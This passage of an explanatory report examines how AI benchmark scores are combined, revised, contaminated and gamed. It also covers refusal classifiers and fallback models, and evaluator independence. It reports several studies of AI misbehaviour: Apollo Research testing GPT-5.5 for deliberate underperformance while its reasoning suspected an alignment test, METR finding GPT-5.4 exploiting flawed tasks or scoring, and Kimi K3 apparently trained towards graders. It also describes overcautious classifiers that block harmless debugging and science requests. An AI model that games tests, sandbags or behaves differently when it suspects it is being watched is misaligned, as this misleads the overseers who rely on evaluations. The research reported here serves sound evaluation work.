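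Merged rankings can also count the same result twice by including both an index and the tests that make it up. Doroshenko lists Claude Opus 4.7's score on Artificial Analysis' index alongside the model's results on AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA, two tests that were part of that index. If all three results feed into the Elo rating, these two tests count more than the others.

Lin and Lin measured how much such duplication matters by listing benchmarks a second time with the same scores. When every entry had equal weight, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, even though the duplicates added no new information. Lin and Lin then gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, so two identical entries that resemble no others would each get half the weight. This cut the average movement to 0.63 places.

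Giving duplicate benchmarks less weight can distort comparisons when models have scores on different benchmarks. If a site lists a test twice at half weight and a model has a score for only one entry, the test counts half as much for that model as for models with both scores. Lin and Lin solved this by calculating weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it had scores.

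### Averaging over the scores that exist

When some scores are missing, a site that averages whatever scores it has for two models can rank them wrongly, even if every score in the table is correct.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 |
| Model B | 88 | 58 | none | 73.0 |

Model A beats Model B on both tests they share, but Model B ranks almost 10 points higher because it has no score on the hardest test. A developer could exploit this by leaving out difficult benchmarks.

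Counting the missing score as zero would give Model B 48.7, which penalizes it for a test that perhaps nobody ran. Using only the shared tests gives A 75 and B 73, which is the right order. This works for two models with many scores in common, but in a table where 90% of the cells are empty, many pairs share few tests or none.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index accounts for the difficulty of each test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The work came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. The index uses the same formula as Anthropic's capability index, in which a model's expected score depends on a slope and on how far the model's capability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty D.

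The slope is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The best fit minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty for extreme values.

In the example, the method puts Model A 0.10 above Model B when every slope is set to 1 and there is no penalty. It rates Test 3 as hard because A scored lower on it than on the other tests, and it predicts that B would score about 37.6% on it. Including that estimate makes B's average 61.2, below A's 63.3.

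C and D have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to all their values would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would halving them all and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale with much larger numbers, so only differences between scores on the same scale are meaningful.

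Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors in the benchmark. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, where guessing yields 25%, a score of 85% becomes (85 − 25) / 75, or 80%. On the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, where at most 57% of the problems were sound, a score of 40% becomes 40 / 57, or about 70%. Epoch AI also drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

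The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, a simplification that Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. The method's prediction errors show where this assumption fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation between models.

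It also treats all scores on a benchmark as comparable, though Ho and colleagues note that outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. When a model has several results on a benchmark, Epoch AI takes the highest, to capture the best the model can do. This favors models that people have tested in more ways.

The difficulty of new benchmarks is harder to estimate. When almost every model scores near zero, a very hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

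Finally, the fit doesn't account for why a score is missing. If Model B's developer ran Test 3, got 15% and didn't publish the result, the formula would still predict 37.6%. The method removes the advantage of skipping a hard test, but a developer can still gain by hiding an unusually bad result.

### One model at 61, 53 and 57

An index also changes when its owner changes the tests in it. When GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

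On 4 September Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.2, on which Astra scored four points above Sol but still below Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within days. By 9 September, Astra's score was 53, six points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1. On the current version, 5.0.1, Astra scores 57.

So the 61 and the 57 are both correct, and neither the fall to 53 nor the rise to 57 means the model changed. The revisions removed some tests and added others. For version 4.3 of the index, Artificial Analysis replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. The test makes up 10% of the index, so that difference accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead.

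Astra also made up its three-point gap to Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index of programming agents. By 9 September both had 62.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the revisions. It removed GPQA Diamond because leading models had almost reached the maximum score, and it raised the share of the index with private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, which makes the tests harder to train for. It had been working on version 5 for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable during major launches. But someone who saw only the launch-day ranking would have a different view of Astra from someone who looked a week later.

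Mixing scores from different versions can produce large errors. On 9 June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9. A table that put this next to Astra's 53 from September would show Astra 12 points behind, but on version 4.3 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 53 to 50. The earlier release of version 4.0 in January caused a similar drop, from 73 to 50 or below for the top models, according to VentureBeat.

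Copied descriptions go out of date in the same way. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeated the launch-day verdict that Astra offered "similar performance" to Sol. A week later, Artificial Analysis itself reported the six-point lead.

Even within a version, GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort, so its score should be listed with the effort level. Grading can also change. With version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis switched to newer AI models as graders on several tests, and scores rose slightly.

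Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of AI models, avoids most of these problems by keeping a separate card for each version of the index. If a model has no score on version 5.0, he enters "N/A", even if it had one on version 4.3.2. But when Artificial Analysis shows an estimate for a model it hasn't finished testing, he records the estimate.

### What aggregators do well

Despite these errors, a large, uneven collection of scores can be more informative than a small, tidy one. Lin and Lin ranked the same models by the same method using either ten well-known benchmarks or their full collection, then checked how well each ranking predicted the order of models on held-out benchmarks. The average correlation rose from 0.804 with the ten benchmarks to 0.839 with the full collection, where 1 would be a perfect match. Weighting all benchmarks equally predicted the order just as well, so the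 improvement came from the extra scores.

Sites that run tests can also find information that a launch table leaves out. Anthropic said that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded them in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions. The two figures are compatible because ordinary users ask fewer science questions, but the second is more useful to a scientist choosing a model.

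The simplest way for aggregator sites to help is to show which scores are missing. A blank cell or an asterisk shows a buyer which score to ask for, and a source link lets anyone repeat the check on Fable 5's 64.5% in a few minutes. When a site presents an estimate as if it were a measurement, buyers can't see that a score is missing, and no one has a source to check.

Outsiders face the same difficulty with other figures that companies keep private. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models had typically been too high. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Comparing several outside estimates would not have revealed the error if they were all too high.

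## What can outside testers see, and how independent are they?

Most outside testers have the same access to a model as a paying customer. They send prompts through the developer's API and grade the replies. This shows what customers get, but testers need more access to find out what the model could do without its safety filters, how it reached an answer, or whether the developer has recently changed it. The developer decides which testers get that access.

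| Form of access | What a tester can establish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How well the product works for customers | The developer controls filters and updates |
| Early access before launch | The same, in time for launch day | The developer picks the testers, and time is short |
| Access with safeguards removed | What the underlying model can do in blocked subjects | Few testers get it, and customers can't buy that version |
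| Access to the model's reasoning | Whether the model cheated or noticed the test | Written reasoning can be incomplete |
| The model's weights | The same model's results, at any later date | Most leading developers keep their weights private |

Early access can leave gaps in the results. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's ARC-AGI-3 score at only one effort level, high, because the testing window was short. OpenAI later compared that score with GPT-6 Astra's best result from six effort levels.

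Access to reasoning can change how a tester reads a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might get it blocked from release, then checked whether it would fail on purpose. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so the correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem.

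Reading a model's runs closely can also change its capability score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, outside testers often couldn't tell how much of a score came from it and how much from its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry topics, and for distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic said it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. For the time being, they covered most requests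 in biology and chemistry, subjects that make up a large part of science benchmarks such as GPQA.

Most evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they had to test Fable 5 with its safeguards. Anthropic's own apps automatically switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API returned a refusal unless the tester had turned on fallback.

Both arrangements can mislead an automated test. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a normal response with a special stop code, so a harness that looks only for an answer letter would mark the refusal as a wrong answer. In Claude Code, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the switch to another model appeared in a separate log entry and not in the reply, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Inspect, a test harness from UK AISI, now lets testers choose a fallback model,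 or record the refusal and the policy area that triggered it.

Evaluators handled the problem differently. Artificial Analysis (2026) turned on fallback, which let Opus 4.8 answer some questions in Fable 5's place, and counted those answers towards Fable 5's score. How often this happened depended on the subject. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test, but on only 2% of the office tasks.

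Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used fallback, because the API had refused so many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 94.1% in Anthropic's system card. Vals AI also published results that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 55.56% under that rule and fell from second place to 94th.

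We can learn almost nothing about Fable 5's knowledge of science from the fall of 37.6 points. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the questions after Fable 5 refused them. Either model could have given the 6.8% of final answers that were wrong, so Fable 5 refused between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. On the rest, its accuracy was between 89% (55.56 / 62.4) and 100% (55.56 / 55.6).

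A reader who looked only at Vals AI's overall index would have missed all this, because counting refusals as failures lowered the index just slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

### Three ways to count a refusal

Refusals were still frequent when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks on which another model helped. The last column below shows a third score, calculated from Vals AI's figures, that covers only the tasks Fable 5.1 did alone.

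| Model and test | Fallback answers count | Refusals count as failures | Only tasks without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89% to 100% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, another model helped Fable 5.1 with 195 of the 262 tasks, and 32 of those were solved. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the other 67 by itself.

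The 22.9% score is the relevant one for a company that plans to turn on fallback, because it measures the service the company will get. Without fallback, the company should expect a score of about 10.7%. The 41.8% score comes closest to describing Fable 5.1 itself, but it leaves out three quarters of the test, and the tasks the classifiers let through may have been the easier ones. None of the three scores measures how dangerous the model would be without its filters, because measuring that requires testing a version with the safeguards removed.

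### Does the 35% refusal rate add up?

Agents' Last Exam is a test of long professional tasks, such as parsing financial filings or animating a 3D character. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through those. It reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall.

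These figures don't fit together. If 35% of the tasks had a switch, the overall pass rate should be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

An overall rate of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks had a switch.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overall scores of 22.0% for Fable 5, 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Its main table has a single score for Fable 5, without a separate entry for tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. The public test set has 152 tasks. Passing 33 of them would give 21.7% and passing 34 would give 22.4%, so 22.0% can't come from a single run and is probably an average over repeated runs.

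The other percentages do fit a single run. If Fable 5 did 101 tasks alone and passed 23, its pass rate was 22.8%. On the same tasks, 24 passes would give GPT-5.5 its reported 23.8%, and 16 would give Opus 4.8 its 15.8%. Nine passes on the other 51 tasks, which had a switch, would give 17.6%. Tasks with a switch would then be 34% of the total, so the reported 35% would be about right and the overall score would come from a different set of runs. This is only an inference from rounded percentages, but it could be checked against the run logs.

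It also puts the ranking in perspective. On the tasks Fable 5 did alone, it finished one task behind GPT-5.5.

### A private test meets a retention rule

ARC Prize didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for models of this class, to detect misuse spread over many requests. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person looked at it. ARC Prize requires every developer it tests to agree to keep no data, because its private games lose their value if they leak. It offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions.

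There are good reasons for both rules. Together they meant nobody could check Fable 5 on a test Anthropic had never seen, unless the test's owner accepted Anthropic's promise. Some other evaluators also held back their private prompts. ARC Prize's results now include Fable 5.2, so ARC Prize and Anthropic have presumably reached an arrangement for later models.

### What changed after the launch

One of Fable 5's original safeguards would have been much harder for testers to deal with because it was invisible. It was meant to make the model less useful for developing frontier AI models. Anthropic estimated, in a description quoted in Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. An evaluator testing AI research skills could easily have been in that small share, and would have recorded a low score with no refusal or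 log entry to explain it.

After criticism, Anthropic replaced this safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 and said the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card.

Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it under the same name but with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two versions. On APEX-SWE, a software-engineering test, the score fell from 65.5% in June to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from debugging tasks, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on tasks that involve connecting software systems fell by 2 points, and the score on Mercor's test of office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. This pattern fits Mercor's explanation that the new classifier flags harmless debugging requests. A tester who got 55% after the re-release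 might have concluded that the June score was exaggerated, though both scores were correct when Mercor measured them.

Biology remained difficult with Fable 5.1. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that most refusals on several of the company's benchmarks came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. LatchBio recommends a fallback model so that users don't lose their progress. The issue extends beyond the Fable models, because Anthropic now uses such classifiers on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

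### Early access and money

Artificial Analysis and Mercor tested Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic decided who could test early, and early testers can publish on launch day, when most people are paying attention. An evaluator that depends on launch-day traffic has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

Some evidence suggests that early access doesn't prevent evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings. Artificial Analysis reported a higher fallback rate than Anthropic did, and its launch-day index put GPT-6 Astra level with the model it was replacing. But readers see only what evaluators publish, so they can't tell whether a lab has stopped giving a critic early access.

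Funding creates a similar problem, and the best-known case is Epoch AI's FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that it was keeping a separate set hidden from OpenAI to check this.

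None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, and the funding did not stop Epoch AI from publishing its own, much lower score for o3 four months later. But a verbal promise is weak, and the contributors could have asked for stronger protection if they had known.

Smaller payments matter too. OpenRouter paid for the credits Epoch AI used to compare companies that host open-weight models. Epoch AI disclosed this and says it kept full editorial control. It also reported the fault with OpenRouter's effort setting. Agents' Last Exam has funding from Snorkel AI, a data company that publishes its own benchmarks.

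Some leaderboard sites work for the developers they rank. LLM Stats' *Evaluation for frontier models* offers to test developers' unreleased models on the same benchmarks as its public leaderboard. A developer can use this service to catch problems before launch, but can also test several versions, keep the one with the best score and say nothing about the others. ARC Prize tells developers not to treat its tests as a development tool, partly to avoid this kind of selection.

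### The best of ten variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the Arena had let some developers test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. The researchers also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A developer can use such data to tune a model to the preferences of the Arena's users. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they also had an interest in the outcome.

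Private testing raises the published score even when the variants are all equally good. Each variant's rating has some chance error, and the developer picks the variant with the luckiest one. A single rating has a 6.7% chance of landing more than 1.5 standard errors above its true value. The chance that none of ten ratings does so is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten scores will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, and by more than 1.5 standard errors about half the time.

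| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

If the standard error of a rating is 5 points, the best of ten variants will look about 8 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 10 points better. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so even a developer that tests five gets a sizeable advantage over one that tests only its final model.

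The effect is smaller on a fixed benchmark because all the variants answer the same questions and so share some of the luck. Given the rough estimate that GPQA Diamond scores vary by 1.3 points between runs, the best of ten variants would still score about 2 points too high.

The Arena replied that any developer could submit variants, and that submitting more of them than others did wasn't unfair. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models the public couldn't use. This defence is partly right, since variants usually do differ in quality and choosing the best one is ordinary engineering. The chosen model may well be better than the rest, but its score is still inflated by luck.

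New votes after the release reduce that error. Suppose the winning variant had 3,000 votes when the developer chose it and collects another 27,000 from the public. If the rating combines all 30,000, about a tenth of the original excess remains. But if the developer quotes the rating in its launch announcement, before the new votes come in, that figure includes the full excess.

Fresh votes don't help if the model being tested differs from the one the developer releases. In April 2025, Meta advertised a second-place Arena rating for Llama 4 Maverick, but the rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download entered the ranking at about 32nd. The Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened its policies. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out a few weeks later, the Arena also said it would change how it chooses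 which models to show voters.

### Rules for outside tests

In the guidance it published on 29 May 2026, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to say what kind of claim a test supports, and to choose the setup accordingly:

- To show what a model can do at its best, testers should use the strongest tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- To compare models, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses.
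- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

The token budget can make a large difference to a model's score. In hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the upper limit. OpenAI says testers should describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

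OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for cheating, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and to report whether refusals affected the result and in how many samples. Fable 5 came out 11 days later and showed why reporting refusals matters. Vals AI's counts for Fable 5.1 are a good example of this reporting.

The guidance is partly self-interested. OpenAI asks evaluators to test its models' capabilities at least once in Codex, its own programming tool, and suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. Codex makes sense as a baseline for OpenAI's models because customers use it. It is more doubtful as a shared harness, since the choice of harness can change which company's model ranks first.

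According to the guidance, a comparison of systems in different optimized setups should be labeled as such. OpenAI didn't meet this standard three months later, when its launch table for GPT-6 Astra included an ARC-AGI-3 comparison without a note that the rivals had run in a different harness.

The guidance also leaves out independence. Its list of details to report covers the model, the harness, the budget and the checks, but not who paid for the test, who chose it or whether the developer could delay the results.

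ARC Prize's policy covers these points. It accepts donations and API credits from labs, including those whose models it tests, and discloses all of its donors. Sponsors can't see the private tasks or edit or delay results. Staff and board members must declare shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at a lab, and they take no part in decisions about testing that lab's models. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it publishes the results within 30 days of the model's public release. If it has to leave out an effort level, it promises to say so and explain why.

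Three outside academics review ARC Prize's policy, but not each result. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements with developers where applicable, so outsiders can't check every part of the arrangement. The rules are voluntary and give ARC Prize no right to test a model if the developer refuses, unlike an audit backed by law.

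## What does a confirmed score still leave unproved?

To check its setup, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro in OpenAI's own programming tool. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the results matched those OpenAI had reported. OpenAI has since concluded that about 30% of the tasks in that test are broken.

If a second tester reruns a benchmark and gets the same score, that shows the score is reproducible, but not that it is valid, meaning that it supports the claim made with it. Both testers use the same tasks and answer key, so if the key is wrong, both will mark the same correct answers as failures.

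### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code and writes a fix. The harness then runs the project's tests, which the model can't see. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, and the first is faulty tests. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task asks for a change to a diagram tool, and its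 tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never gives. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't mention.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks have errors. OpenAI may have used a broader definition of a fault, but it reviewed only about a quarter of the tasks, so more than 82 tasks could be faulty.

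OpenAI's second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a setting that the task doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memory could therefore add about as many points to a score as those six months of apparent progress.

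OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which shows that they had been trained on part of the test. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected, so we can't tell from the audit how much this raised the models' scores.

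### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). An earlier outside audit, published on the forum LessWrong as *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's definition of a broken task was broader because it also included tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

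The best score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken tasks. The engineers' count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too lenient, because it guesses an unstated requirement, or because it has seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

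OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a model had often failed, so it couldn't find lenient tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looks mainly at fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 fixes by five models. The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. They didn't know which fixes were which, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

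Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different today.

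### Questions the model has already seen

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 paper from Xinxu AI and the research group GAIR, describes a more direct test for contamination. It works on base models, which have been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers give the model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it answers. A base model naturally continues with more questions in the same style. If it has memorized the benchmark, these may include questions from the test set that weren't in the prompt.

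The researchers count a question as leaked only if the model reproduces all of it, including the answer options and the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash reproduced four programming problems in their original order, along with a misspelling of "example".

They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. They also recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

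| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked, HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| Leaked, OpenBookQA (basic science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Leaked, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Leaked, GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
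| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but its 16.6-point loss doesn't measure how much memory added to its score, because the recalculation also removes credit for leaked questions the model could have answered without help. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions without a detected leak, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Memory added only about 5 points on this test if the questions without a detected leak were new to the model and as hard as the others, but the effect could be much larger if ERNIE had seen many of them too.

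The method can't show that a model wasn't trained on the test. It misses paraphrased questions, and a model may have memorized an answer without reproducing the question. It can also raise false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can produce the other, and the method flagged 13% to 14% of that test as leaked for all four models. Outsiders also need a base model they can run themselves, which rules out most leading models.

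Other researchers change the questions instead. MaxxBench, by Gavin and Justin Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. *Benchleaking* repeated the comparison and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. This method works on finished products, but a drop could also mean that the altered tasks are harder.

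In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the questions. In their control condition, one copy of a model passed the full question to a second copy, which answered it. In the other conditions, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant text, and the last copy answered from what it received. Several models did better on the damaged questions than on the intact ones, when they should have done no better. Song and colleagues think the scattered clues triggered memories of the benchmark. This is weaker evidence than a model reciting the test, because they used only 100 questions, and seeing several rewordings of a question might help a model for reasons unrelated to memory.

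A developer can also train a model towards a benchmark without using its questions. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 had coding scores close to those of GPT-5.6 and Mythos but performed more like the older Claude Opus 4.6 on LatchBio's biology tests. In its reasoning, the model often referred to a "grader", even when there was none. Without those references, the gap in scores would be weak evidence of such training, because a model can simply be better at programming than at biology.

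### Do tests of the same ability agree?

A benchmark with sound, unseen questions can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each was meant to measure. Two tests of the same thing should rank the models in a similar order and agree more than tests of different things do. The researchers left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because their scores were too close together or depended too much on answer format.

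Capability tests mostly ranked the models similarly, largely regardless of which ability each test was labeled as measuring. Rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as closely as they matched those from other reasoning tests. A high score on a reasoning test is therefore decent evidence that a model is good in general, but it doesn't show much about whether the model is especially good at reasoning.

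Safety tests with the same label often disagreed. For bias and for refusing harmful requests, the correlation between two such tests was frequently close to zero or negative, so a model could rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another. Tests that use an AI judge resembled one another more than tests with the same label did.

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell from the text. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result in a commercial launch, so a developer that reports a higher BBQ score as a reduction in bias may have built a model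 that reasons better and is just as biased.

A single score can't support a general statement such as "less biased" if another reasonable test would give a different result. Low agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, though. Bias may be several separate things, and many benchmarks define their subject so loosely that Desai and colleagues had to assign the labels themselves.

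### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

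Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was correct for the harness with OpenAI's memory features. In the launch post, OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels and in effect matched people on this benchmark.

Kamradt's statement follows from the result, but Brockman's needs much more evidence. The ARC Prize games test important parts of general intelligence, such as exploration and planning, but not whether a model can run a project or use ordinary office software. In the same launch post, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Astra improved on its predecessor's 65.7% but still missed more than a quarter of the available score.

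ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web reported, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking. Brockman could still be right, and OpenAI had other evidence, including Astra's help with a result about gaps between prime numbers. But another perfect score on the same games would not help settle whether he is right.

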